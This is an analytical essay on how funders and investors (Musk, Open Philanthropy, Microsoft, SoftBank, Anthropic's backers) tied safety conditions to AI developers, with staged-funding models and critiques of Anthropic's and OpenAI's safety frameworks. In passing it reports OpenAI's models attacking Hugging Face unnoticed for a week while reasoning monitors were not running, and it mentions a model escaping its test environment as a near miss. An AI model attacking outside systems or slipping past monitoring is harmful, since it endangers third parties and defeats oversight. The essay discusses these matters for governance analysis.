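Elon Musk was an early investor in DeepMind. In December 2015 he, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, after concluding that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling in his later lawsuit (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). This included quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020.

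OpenAI's founders agreed at the start that safety should be a "first-class requirement". But Musk says he gave his money on two other conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI's lawyers deny that the gifts came with a commitment to stay a nonprofit. They also say that Musk himself pushed for a for-profit company and left when he failed to gain control of it (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

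Musk put the nonprofit condition in writing most clearly in an email of September 2017. By then the founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI, and they were arguing about what kind of company to set up. Musk told the others either to leave and do something on their own or to continue as a nonprofit. He said he would give no more money until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member who worked for Musk.

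Musk's support was conditional, and he could stop paying if OpenAI broke the condition. But the email did not specify how long the commitment had to last or what OpenAI would owe him if it changed its mind. Brockman's private notes suggest that the assurances did little to settle whether OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. In November 2017, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, and that if they switched to a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie".

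Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 but kept paying its rent, which came to just under $10 million more. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, to which it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the financial terms in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement a few days before it came out. Musk did not respond to either draft, but he then asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. He made his last payment in September 2020, so he kept up part of his support for 18 months after the event his condition was supposed to prevent.

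### What the court decided, and what it left open

Musk first sued in February 2024 and brought the federal case that August. OpenAI (2025) argued that he had no right to sue and that there was no charitable trust to enforce. To create such a trust, a donor must show an intention to create it, hand over property and set a charitable purpose. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion while the case continued. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025), which put the gifts at over $44 million.

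In January 2026 the judge let the claim go to trial. She held that a donor who gives for a charitable purpose has enough of an interest to sue if the charity abandons it. Musk had sent much of his money through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which take ownership of a gift and let the donor recommend where it goes. OpenAI said this had cut his connection to the money, but she disagreed.

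One of the precedents in her ruling involved a much firmer condition. A donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, to support basic research. If the university did not meet the terms, the professorship would pass to another medical school. The university took the money but failed to appoint a qualified person, and a court allowed the donor to sue. That donor had specified the duty, the consequence of failing and the next recipient in advance, while Musk, in his emails, specified only a structure that he wanted OpenAI to keep.

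At the trial of his own case in Oakland, Musk asked the court to return more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the restructuring. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives August 2021 as the cut-off for the first claim. Gold and Delouya report that the jury found Musk had known of the conduct he complained about as early as 2021.

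No one has ruled on whether OpenAI broke a promise, because the verdict form required jurors to stop once they found that a claim was filed too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). Musk said he would appeal and asked for a separate final judgment so that he could do so immediately. By October 2026 the judge had not granted one, and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. His company xAI has an appeal against OpenAI, but in a different case about trade secrets. Musk's remaining claims concern competition, and the judge appointed a mediator for them in July, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026).

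A donor's condition can thus reach a California court even if nobody wrote it into a contract. But Musk's experience suggests that a backer has to watch for a breach and act quickly. In 2019 a court would have had to unwind only a new subsidiary. By 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion. According to De Vynck in *All of Musk’s claims in lawsuit against OpenAI rejected in federal trial*, a victory for Musk would have paralysed the company, because it relies on outside investors to pay its staff and train its models. A judge would have to think hard before ordering that, even with strong evidence of a broken promise.

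Musk's two terms might not have made OpenAI safer even if they had been perfectly enforced. A nonprofit can be careless, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has been open-sourced.

### Open Philanthropy's board seat

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a funder backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, doubted whether open release was wise. In its published reasoning for its OpenAI grant, it warned that institutions might need to keep some major breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It added that OpenAI had since moved closer to this view and that it no longer knew of any clear disagreement between the two.

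Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, announced in March 2017, was worth $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support, which OpenAI could spend on any part of its work. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work, and he planned to visit the office about once a week. Open Philanthropy said openly that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on the money.

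Open Philanthropy also planned an informal review each year and a deeper one before any renewal. In the deeper review, it would ask whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force for reducing potential risks from advanced AI", and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping OpenAI become a positive force for safety. A good answer to either question might have been enough, because the two were joined by "and/or". Open Philanthropy set no measure or threshold for either question and named no outside judge.

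If OpenAI had given a bad answer, it would have lost only the next grant. In July 2019, while Open Philanthropy's grant was still running, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, a hundred times the grant's annual amount. By the time the renewal was due, the threat of withholding it could not have mattered much to OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the deeper review, and it made no other publicly known grant to OpenAI. This is weak evidence that it was disappointed, because OpenAI had found far larger sources of money by then and another grant would have achieved little even if Open Philanthropy had been delighted with the first.

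Personal ties would have made it hard to present any review as independent. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. They probably gave it a better view of the laboratory than most donors get, but they also made it socially harder to reach an unfavourable conclusion.

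### Did OpenAI gain money or an endorsement?

The grant drew criticism at once. Supporters thought $30 million was a bargain for a board seat because it was only about 3% of the billion dollars that OpenAI's founders had announced. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the low price was a bad sign. If OpenAI did not need the money, it must have wanted something else, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's visible approval. People deciding later where to put money for AI safety would see the grant and assume that experts had judged OpenAI a good choice.

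Readers of Hoffman's post objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it had little need for approval. One pointed out that donors had only pledged the $1 billion, so $30 million could be a large share of the cash it had. Hoffman answered that this would be worse, because Open Philanthropy would then have substantially enlarged an organisation he believed was increasing the risk from AI.

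The objection about pledges was sound. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors while it was purely a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's share was therefore closer to a fifth than to 3%, which undermines Hoffman's reason for thinking the money was only a formality. The other half of his argument still holds, because a grant that large did help OpenAI grow.

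Karnofsky defended the decision in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that OpenAI had sped up AI and added to the excitement about it, which left the world less time to prepare. But he thought a company doing similar work in OpenAI's place would probably have cared less about the risks. He also said the grant should be judged separately from OpenAI as a whole, because much of its purpose was to take part in early decisions. Outsiders cannot check how well this worked, since Open Philanthropy has said very little about what he changed while he was on the board.

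### Who could undo the board's decision in 2023?

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. The three-year grant had ended by then, so she owed her seat more to the people and ideas the grant had brought into OpenAI than to any right Open Philanthropy still held.

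On 17 November 2023 Toner and three other directors (Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Sutskever) dismissed Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Formally, the board had the kind of power a safety-minded donor might hope for. The directors controlled the nonprofit, the nonprofit controlled the business, and Microsoft had no seat on the board even though it had agreed to invest $13 billion in three rounds.

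Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft offered to hire them. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

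The directors reversed their decision without being overruled by a court or shareholder vote, because other people controlled what OpenAI needed to operate. The for-profit company had employed the staff since 2019. Microsoft supplied the computing power and held licences to some of the technology, so it could have carried on much of the work with the same people. If the directors had kept Altman out, they might have been left in charge of very little. Toner reportedly told executives that allowing the company to collapse could be consistent with its mission, but the other remaining directors were not willing to go that far.

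This is a soft budget constraint applied to governance, because OpenAI's directors stood to lose more by holding firm than by giving way.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety conditions than many accounts imply. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and found, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, that it resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors gave employees almost no explanation, and a board that had published specific reasons might have kept more of the staff on its side. The crisis showed that the board could not remove the chief executive, but nobody knows whether the same employees would have threatened to leave over, for example, a decision to delay one dangerous model.

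A nonprofit foundation still oversees OpenAI after the restructuring of October 2025. Its position now depends partly on the restructuring agreements, which give public officials some power to defend it. Officials used no such power in 2023.

### Anthropic and the displacement argument

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. That May they raised $124 million in a round that included Moskovitz and was led by Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and has long funded research on AI risk. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave heavily to causes including AI safety, led the next round, which raised $580 million in April 2022.

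Tallinn, who had also put money into DeepMind, has defended such investments by arguing that a promising AI company will find money somewhere. An investor who cares about safety can therefore take a place that would otherwise go to one who doesn't, and gain a chance to be heard. In 2023, however, he told the news site Semafor that although Anthropic paid more attention to safety than other companies, he was not sure that it, or anyone, should be working on something so dangerous.

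The argument that a careful investor displaces less careful ones depends on how much other money is on offer. Suppose a company wants to raise $100 million and less careful investors would gladly provide all of it. If a careful investor provides $40 million of the round, the company grows no larger than it would have, and the less careful investors have to put that $40 million elsewhere. But if the others would have provided only $60 million, the careful investor displaces nobody and the company has $40 million more to spend. Someone who believes in displacement should therefore prefer the most popular rounds, but a single investor has the least influence in those rounds because the company can easily replace them.

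The investors who missed out on Anthropic could also put their 40 into a rival. Critics add that Anthropic became another competitor in a race that already had too many. Gan's model of racing laboratories gives this objection some support, although it assumes that all the laboratories are alike. The objection is weaker if Anthropic is careful enough to change what its rivals do. Its supporters say it has influenced them by publishing a safety framework early and showing that a company can sell safer models.

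An investor's concern for safety does not pass to the next owner of the shares unless the company's own rules require it. Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and in 2024 its bankruptcy estate sold the Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. The largest buyer was a state-backed investment company from Abu Dhabi. If Bankman-Fried's money had kept out a less careful investor, the effect lasted about two years.

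Anthropic did write such rules. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, described publicly in 2023, have no financial stake in the company. The trust owns a special class of shares that lets it choose some of the directors, rising in stages to a majority of the board. Large investors have less say than their investments would normally give them. Google owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no votes, no board seat and no right to observe board meetings, according to court documents obtained by the New York Times. Amazon, which had promised $8 billion by then, had no board seat.

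These rules are more robust than an email or an annual review because they are part of the company's governing documents, and directors appointed by the trust do not depend on investors for their seats. However, Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Critics have complained that it did not publish how large that majority must be. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how easily investors could get rid of the trust.

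Limits on voting also don't restrict the kind of power that mattered most at OpenAI in 2023. Google and Amazon supply much of Anthropic's computing power, and its employees can leave no matter who chooses the board. No public dispute on the scale of OpenAI's is known to have tested the trust. If one occurs, the trustees will need the staff to believe them, and the company will need computing power from suppliers that can tolerate the trustees' decision.

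### How commercial backers wrote their terms

When Microsoft gave OpenAI discounted computing in 2016, it asked only to be named as a sponsor. Its $1 billion investment in 2019 came with far more specific terms. Microsoft would be the only supplier of cloud computing to both the nonprofit and its new subsidiary. It would also have the exclusive right to sell products based on one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model as open source. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion in profits.

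Those terms conflicted with one of the conditions that Musk says he had set. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had already asked colleagues in March 2018, after reading about OpenAI's commercial plans, whether its big donors knew of them. In the 2019 agreements, OpenAI stated that they would not breach its obligations to anyone else. This gave Microsoft written protection against the claims of earlier backers, who had no written protection against Microsoft.

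SoftBank's condition in 2025 was even simpler. It had promised $30 billion of a $40 billion round, but its share would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by 31 December, according to the Norwegian newspaper Finansavisen, citing CNBC. Anyone could check whether OpenAI had met the deadline, and the cost of missing it was known in advance. SoftBank also still held the money. OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, according to iDNES.cz's *Musk prohrál soud s OpenAI. Jak zdůvodnila porota své rozhodnutí*, about two months before the deadline.

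OpenAI wanted to restructure anyway, so its compliance does not prove that the threat changed its behaviour. The threat probably did affect Microsoft and California's attorney general, who both had to approve the restructuring and knew that $10 billion depended on it.

By 2024 OpenAI was also setting conditions for its investors. In a round that raised $6.6 billion, it asked them not to fund five companies it saw as close competitors. Anonymous sources told Reuters that these were Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Perplexity and Glean (TimesLIVE, *OpenAI tells investors to not invest in five AI startups*). A popular developer can evidently set terms for its backers. The request may also matter for safety. It discouraged investors from supporting a company that might prove more careful, though it could equally have slowed the race by keeping money from rivals. Musk and xAI now claim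 in court that such limits on investors harm competition. The judge has expressed doubts because competition in AI is so fierce, but she has asked for further argument before deciding.

| Backer or owner, and what it agreed or was told | What breaking the term would cost the other side | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2014: an ethics board for DeepMind | Nothing that outsiders could see | Google never named the board's members |
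| Musk, 2017: OpenAI stays a nonprofit | His future gifts, and possibly a lawsuit | For-profit arm in 2019; claims dismissed as late in 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy, 2017: a board seat and reviews | The next grant | No public review or further grant |
| Microsoft, 2019: exclusive computing and a licence | A breach of contract with its main investor | The partners widened the terms in 2021 and 2023 |
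| SoftBank, 2025: restructuring by the end of the year | $10 billion | OpenAI restructured in October |

Commercial backers wanted things that were easier to define. A lawyer can define a change of corporate form or an exclusive licence in a paragraph, but nobody in 2017 could have defined "a positive force for AI safety" as precisely. Still, the difference was partly a choice. Open Philanthropy could have asked for a published annual report on safety work, or held back the third year's $10 million until an outsider had reviewed the first two years, without requiring anyone to measure how safe OpenAI's models were.

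Newer funding rounds show no public sign that investors have learned this lesson. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had about ten employees and no product. Its declared purpose is to build a safe superintelligence and nothing else, but that declaration gives investors no remedy if the company departs from it. Discovery Loop's status as a public benefit corporation leaves its investors in the same position. Neither company is publicly known to have agreed to any safety condition with its investors. Private contracts could contain some, but secret conditions do little to reassure outsiders, as DeepMind's ethics board showed.

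### Would the developers have been different without the money?

Even people who know the details of the OpenAI grant disagree about what it changed. Its defenders point out that OpenAI existed before Open Philanthropy funded it. Without the grant, they say, the original donors might have given more, or OpenAI would have run short of money earlier and set up its for-profit arm before 2019. On this account, the grant may even have slightly delayed the commercial race.

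Sceptics reply that advanced AI research involves luck and that money buys more attempts, so an extra $30 million might have paid for the experiment that impressed Microsoft. Others think the money mattered less than the grant's effect on hiring, because it encouraged researchers worried about AI risk to work at OpenAI. Those researchers may have made OpenAI more careful, but they were also skilled enough to make its models more powerful.

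Altman testified that Musk's departure had put OpenAI "in a very difficult place", and within 18 months it had signed its first large agreement with Microsoft. A defender of unconditional support could argue that Musk's ultimatum pushed OpenAI towards a backer with stronger commercial demands. But the founders had already concluded in 2017 that donations would not be enough, so they might have gone to Microsoft with Musk's approval. Nobody can say how long another $20 million a year from him would have delayed that agreement.

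Tallinn's investment in Anthropic's $124 million round is also hard to judge, because the answer depends on what the founders would have done without him. They might have raised the money from an ordinary venture capital firm and accepted weaker rules on governance, raised less and remained a small research group, or stayed at OpenAI and argued for caution there.

The three companies are also an unusual sample because people study them for their success. Some early backers presumably gave money on similar terms to laboratories that then closed or never built anything dangerous, and those terms are poorly documented. A comparison would need developers that started out alike but received support on different terms for reasons unrelated to how careful they were. These three companies and their backers chose each other partly because of what both sides already believed about safety.

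## How can a condition be written before safety can be measured?

If a backer cannot yet measure safety, as was the case for Open Philanthropy in 2017, it has to tie its condition to something it can observe, such as the developer's inputs, process, disclosures or results. These options differ in how soon the backer can check them and in how a developer can comply on paper without becoming safer.

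### What can a backer put a condition on?

Inputs are the staff, money and computing power that a developer devotes to safety work. A backer can check them within weeks from payroll records or usage logs, before the developer has trained a model. But a developer can meet a staffing target by giving new job titles to engineers it already employs. It may also fail to provide what it promised. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) reports that OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but the team ended up with 1% to 2%. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company bought more computing power, because the 20% did not apply to later purchases.

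Process means the steps a developer takes before it acts, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities or getting a named person's approval for a release. A backer can check these from the first model onwards. But a developer can comply in form only, by picking easy tests, ignoring the results of hard ones, or leaving a good safeguard switched off. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations" behind the Hugging Face attack, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring. Requiring OpenAI to have such monitors would not have helped.

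Disclosure includes incident reports and access to models, staff and records. Access can begin on the day both sides sign, while incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong. A developer can redact its reports heavily or send them late. It also cannot report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI, for example, took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. If a backer penalises developers for the number of incidents they report, it punishes those that search hardest for them. It is better to penalise developers for concealing incidents they knew about.

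Outcomes, such as the absence of a serious incident, are closest to what the backer cares about, but they are observed last and reveal little while incidents are rare. In the earlier example, a careful developer failed in 1% of projects and a careless one in 10%. Suppose a backer thinks a developer is equally likely to be either. One project without a failure should raise the backer's estimate that the developer is careful from 50% to about 52%, because most careless developers would also complete one project without a failure. Ten such projects should raise it to only 72%.

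The harm may also be too large for a penalty, such as a clawback, to be of much use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A backer could instead count near misses, such as a model escaping from its test environment. These happen more often than severe harm, but the backer would usually have to rely on the developer to report them.

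| Condition on | When a backer can first check it | How a developer can comply in form only |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Within weeks | Relabel other work as safety work |
| Process | From the first model | Choose easy tests or ignore the results |
| Disclosure | Access at once, incidents after they happen | Redact, delay, or monitor too little to notice |
| Outcomes | After months or years | Be lucky, or hide the incident |

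Access is probably the best condition to ask for first, since the backer needs it to check the other conditions. For instance, a backer with the right to see usage logs could have quickly found out how much computing power OpenAI's safety team was getting.

### What happens to the work nobody measures?

A condition can also make safety work worse. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Because the employee's attention is limited, a bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. A teacher paid by test results, for example, will spend less time encouraging curiosity and more time preparing students for the test. If the unmeasured work matters enough, and the employee would do some of it without a bonus, the best contract can be a fixed salary.

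Suppose a safety team has ten people, who either run a published set of tests or search for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Each activity makes the other more useful, so let the value of the work be the number of people on one multiplied by the number on the other. If the backer pays for each published test the team runs, and the team moves from five people on each activity to nine on testing and one on searching, the value falls from 25 to 9, while the backer would record an 80% increase in testing.

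This is a serious argument for unconditional support, but it applies only to developers that would do the unmeasured work without being paid for it. A backer does not know early on which developers would.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A backer could pay an external assessor to run the standard tests and give the developer's own researchers several years of fixed funding to look for unknown dangers. The backer could also require a minimum number of safety researchers without saying what they should study. This input condition is crude, but it distorts the researchers' choices less than a payment per test.

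### A commitment in three parts

Staged support lets a backer begin before it knows whether a developer is careful. In an invented example, a backer promises 100 and pays it in instalments of 20, 30 and 50, with a review before the second and third. A careful developer passes each review 95% of the time, and a careless one passes 30% of the time. A developer that fails a review receives nothing more.

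| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of receiving the first 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of receiving the next 30 | 95% | 30% |
| Chance of receiving the last 50 | 90.25% | 9% |
| Average total | 93.6 | 33.5 |

The careful developer receives 20 + 0.95 × 30 + 0.9025 × 50, or 93.6, on average. The careless developer receives 33.5 by the same calculation. If the backer supports equal numbers of each, 74% of its money goes to careful developers, compared with 50% if it had paid everyone in full at the start.

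The backer also learns from each review how likely a developer is to be careful. If 1,000 careful and 1,000 careless developers are reviewed, 950 careful and 300 careless ones pass the first review, so a developer that passes has a 76% probability of being careful. About 903 careful developers and 90 careless ones pass both reviews, which raises the probability to 91%. If the backer had initially thought that only one developer in five was careful, the probability after two passes would be just 71%. Nearly one in ten careful developers fails a review and loses money it deserved.

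These results depend on three assumptions. One is that the reviews are independent, meaning that passing the first does not improve a careless developer's chance of passing the second. If the second review repeats the first, with the same tests and blind spots, it adds no information, so the probability of care stays at 76% and careless developers receive 44 on average. A backer should therefore change the reviewers or the tests between stages.

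The example also assumes that each developer's behaviour is fixed. If a developer can choose how careful to be, the payments give it a reason to be careful, but that reason weakens over time. Care before the first review raises the chance of passing by 65 percentage points. A developer that plans to stay careful expects to receive another 77.5 after passing, so care before that review is worth about 50. Care is worth 32.5 before the second review and nothing after the last payment. The developer's most capable model may well come at the end, so the backer has reason to hold some money back until after release.

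A safety record carries over poorly to more capable models, so even if a developer passes both reviews honestly, the results may be weak evidence of how safe its next model will be.

The last assumption is that the backer stops support after a failed review. If it overlooks half of all failed reviews, careless developers receive 60.6 on average instead of 33.5. Careful developers gain only about 3, because they seldom fail. Later evidence from venture capital shows how staging works in practice. How well reviewers can tell careful developers from careless ones is a separate question.

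### Why would a backer not stop?

Suppose the backer is an investor that has paid the first 50, and the developer then fails the second review. The investor's shares will be worth 80 if it pays the last 50 and 10 if it stops. The first 50 is spent either way, so the investor gains 20 by ignoring its own condition, because it has 30 after making the last payment instead of 10.

The developer knows this, so it can offer the investor a few more shares and a promise to do better. If both sides sign an amended contract, the threat disappears. Careful drafting of the original clause does not prevent this renegotiation, because a court will not normally enforce a term that both parties have agreed to drop. The investor is in the same position as Dewatripont and Maskin's lender.

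One remedy is a penalty smaller than total withdrawal. Suppose the investor may withhold 10 of the last 50, and this reduces the value of its shares only from 80 to 72. It then pays 40 and is left with 32, which is more than the 30 it would get by overlooking the failure, so it has good reason to carry out the threat. With reviews as accurate as those above, a careful developer would lose 0.5 on average and a careless one 7, so the penalty would make care worthwhile if care cost the developer less than 6.5. The threat of total withdrawal would be a far stronger incentive if the developer believed it, but in this example the developer has no reason to.

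With escrow, the backer gives the money to a neutral holder at the start, and the holder releases it when the developer meets the condition. This protects the developer if the backer runs short of cash or falsely claims the developer failed. Escrow does little to prevent renegotiation, because the holder will normally release the money if both sides tell it to. The donor of the UCLA professorship guarded against this better by naming the next recipient in advance. A backer could similarly name a safety research institute to receive any payment that a developer forfeits. The investor would then have even more reason to waive a breach, since it would lose the 50 without getting any shares for it. But it would need the consent of the institute, which would gain 50 by refusing.

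If a contract expires automatically, support ends unless someone signs a renewal, and anyone who signs one after a failed review may later have to explain why. Under an ordinary contract, the backer has to decide to stop, which is awkward and easy to postpone. Renewals can still become routine, so the contract should expire soon after a review rather than at the end of a budget year, when the backer may be eager to spend.

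Most contracts also give the other side a period in which to correct a breach. This makes the threat to end support more believable, because a backer will hesitate to end a large project over a late report. But a second chance at the same review helps careless developers most. If anyone who fails may try again once, the careful developer's chance of passing rises from 95% to 99.75% and the careless one's from 30% to 51%. The probability that a developer who has passed two stages is careful then falls from 91% to 79%. The developer should therefore have to fix the particular fault the reviewer found. A correction period makes no sense for breaches that cannot be undone, such as releasing an untested open-source model.

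A third party can decide whether the company has breached the condition, so the backer does not have to accuse a company whose founders it knows and whose shares it owns. This works best if the consequence follows automatically from the decision, because a backer that is free to ignore the decision still has the same reasons to overlook a breach.

A clawback is the hardest of these terms to carry out, because demanding money back could bankrupt the developer and make the backer's shares worthless. Unspent computing credits are easier to recover than money already spent on salaries, so a backer that gives part of its support as credits can more credibly threaten a clawback.

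None of these clauses helps much if other investors are waiting to invest, as they were at Discovery Loop. The threat to withhold funding would influence the developer only if other backers set the same condition or took a failed review as a reason not to invest.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

AI developers themselves wrote many of the industry's most detailed safety conditions. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to put certain safeguards in place before going further if a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

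Anthropic's original policy sorted safeguards into levels and required stricter ones for more capable models. Anthropic said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The promise to pause always had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund found this clause in a footnote. They note that many people nevertheless thought the pause was binding, and that Anthropic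 did not correct them.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), two narrower promises to delay remain:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
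- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned much of what it had promised for later models into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop most states from stealing a model. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy started with strict safeguards and allowed Anthropic to relax them if rivals were careless, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind.

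Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. If it paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its capability thresholds had also turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The US government had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that later models would need. The think tank RAND says that meeting its highest security standard is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

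Williams and Freund also point out that under the old policy, Anthropic itself decided whether its model had reached a threshold. That finding could have forced it to stop work, so it had an incentive not to make it. A backer can avoid this problem by giving the decision to someone who would not bear the consequences.

The old policy did change what Anthropic did when the safeguards were feasible. In May 2025, the company applied stricter protections to a model even though it was unsure whether the model had crossed a threshold for biological weapons. But the pause was supposed to apply when safeguards were not feasible, and Anthropic withdrew that promise before it had to keep it. Giving notice was more honest than breaking the promise later, but it also means that nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have paused.

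Observers disagree about how bad this is. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first, and they still think the change makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. On balance, though, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and they had thought an actual pause unlikely anyway.

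In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". This replaces some process conditions with disclosure. Anthropic still sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It must obtain an outside review only when a report covers an extremely capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. However, the rules for choosing reviewers are strict and exclude anyone with a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with its staff, including a shared home. A similar rule would have barred Holden Karnofsky from reviewing OpenAI for Open Philanthropy in 2017. He later joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0.

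Williams and Freund would have liked Anthropic to promise minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, and to require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Both would have been easy and inexpensive to check.

A developer bound by a contract at least has to persuade its backer before it can change a condition, but Anthropic can change its policy without asking any outsider. The chief executive and another senior officer propose the change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's changelog lists four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026.

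A backer could make such a policy more binding by writing the version current at signing into its contract and requiring the backer's consent for any weaker version. The developer would then need that consent to drop a pause from the policy. But a developer that expects backers to do this may publish a less ambitious policy.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, scored models for risk after safeguards and allowed further development only of those that scored "high" or below. The April 2025 version instead sets two capability thresholds. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

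This framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so, the overall risk does not rise meaningfully and its safeguards remain better than the rival's. These limits are tighter than those in Anthropic's old footnote. But in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic writing as ailabwatch objected that the document does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

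In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 if it breaks this framework. Not For Private Gain calls the framework "watered-down" and lists four commitments it lacks: the halt at Critical, outside testing, full coverage of models used inside the company, and the assignment of key safety judgements to an internal advisory group.

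| | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the top danger level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No release while risk is too high, but no express halt to development |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" use it, if it sees a need and when feasible | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases |
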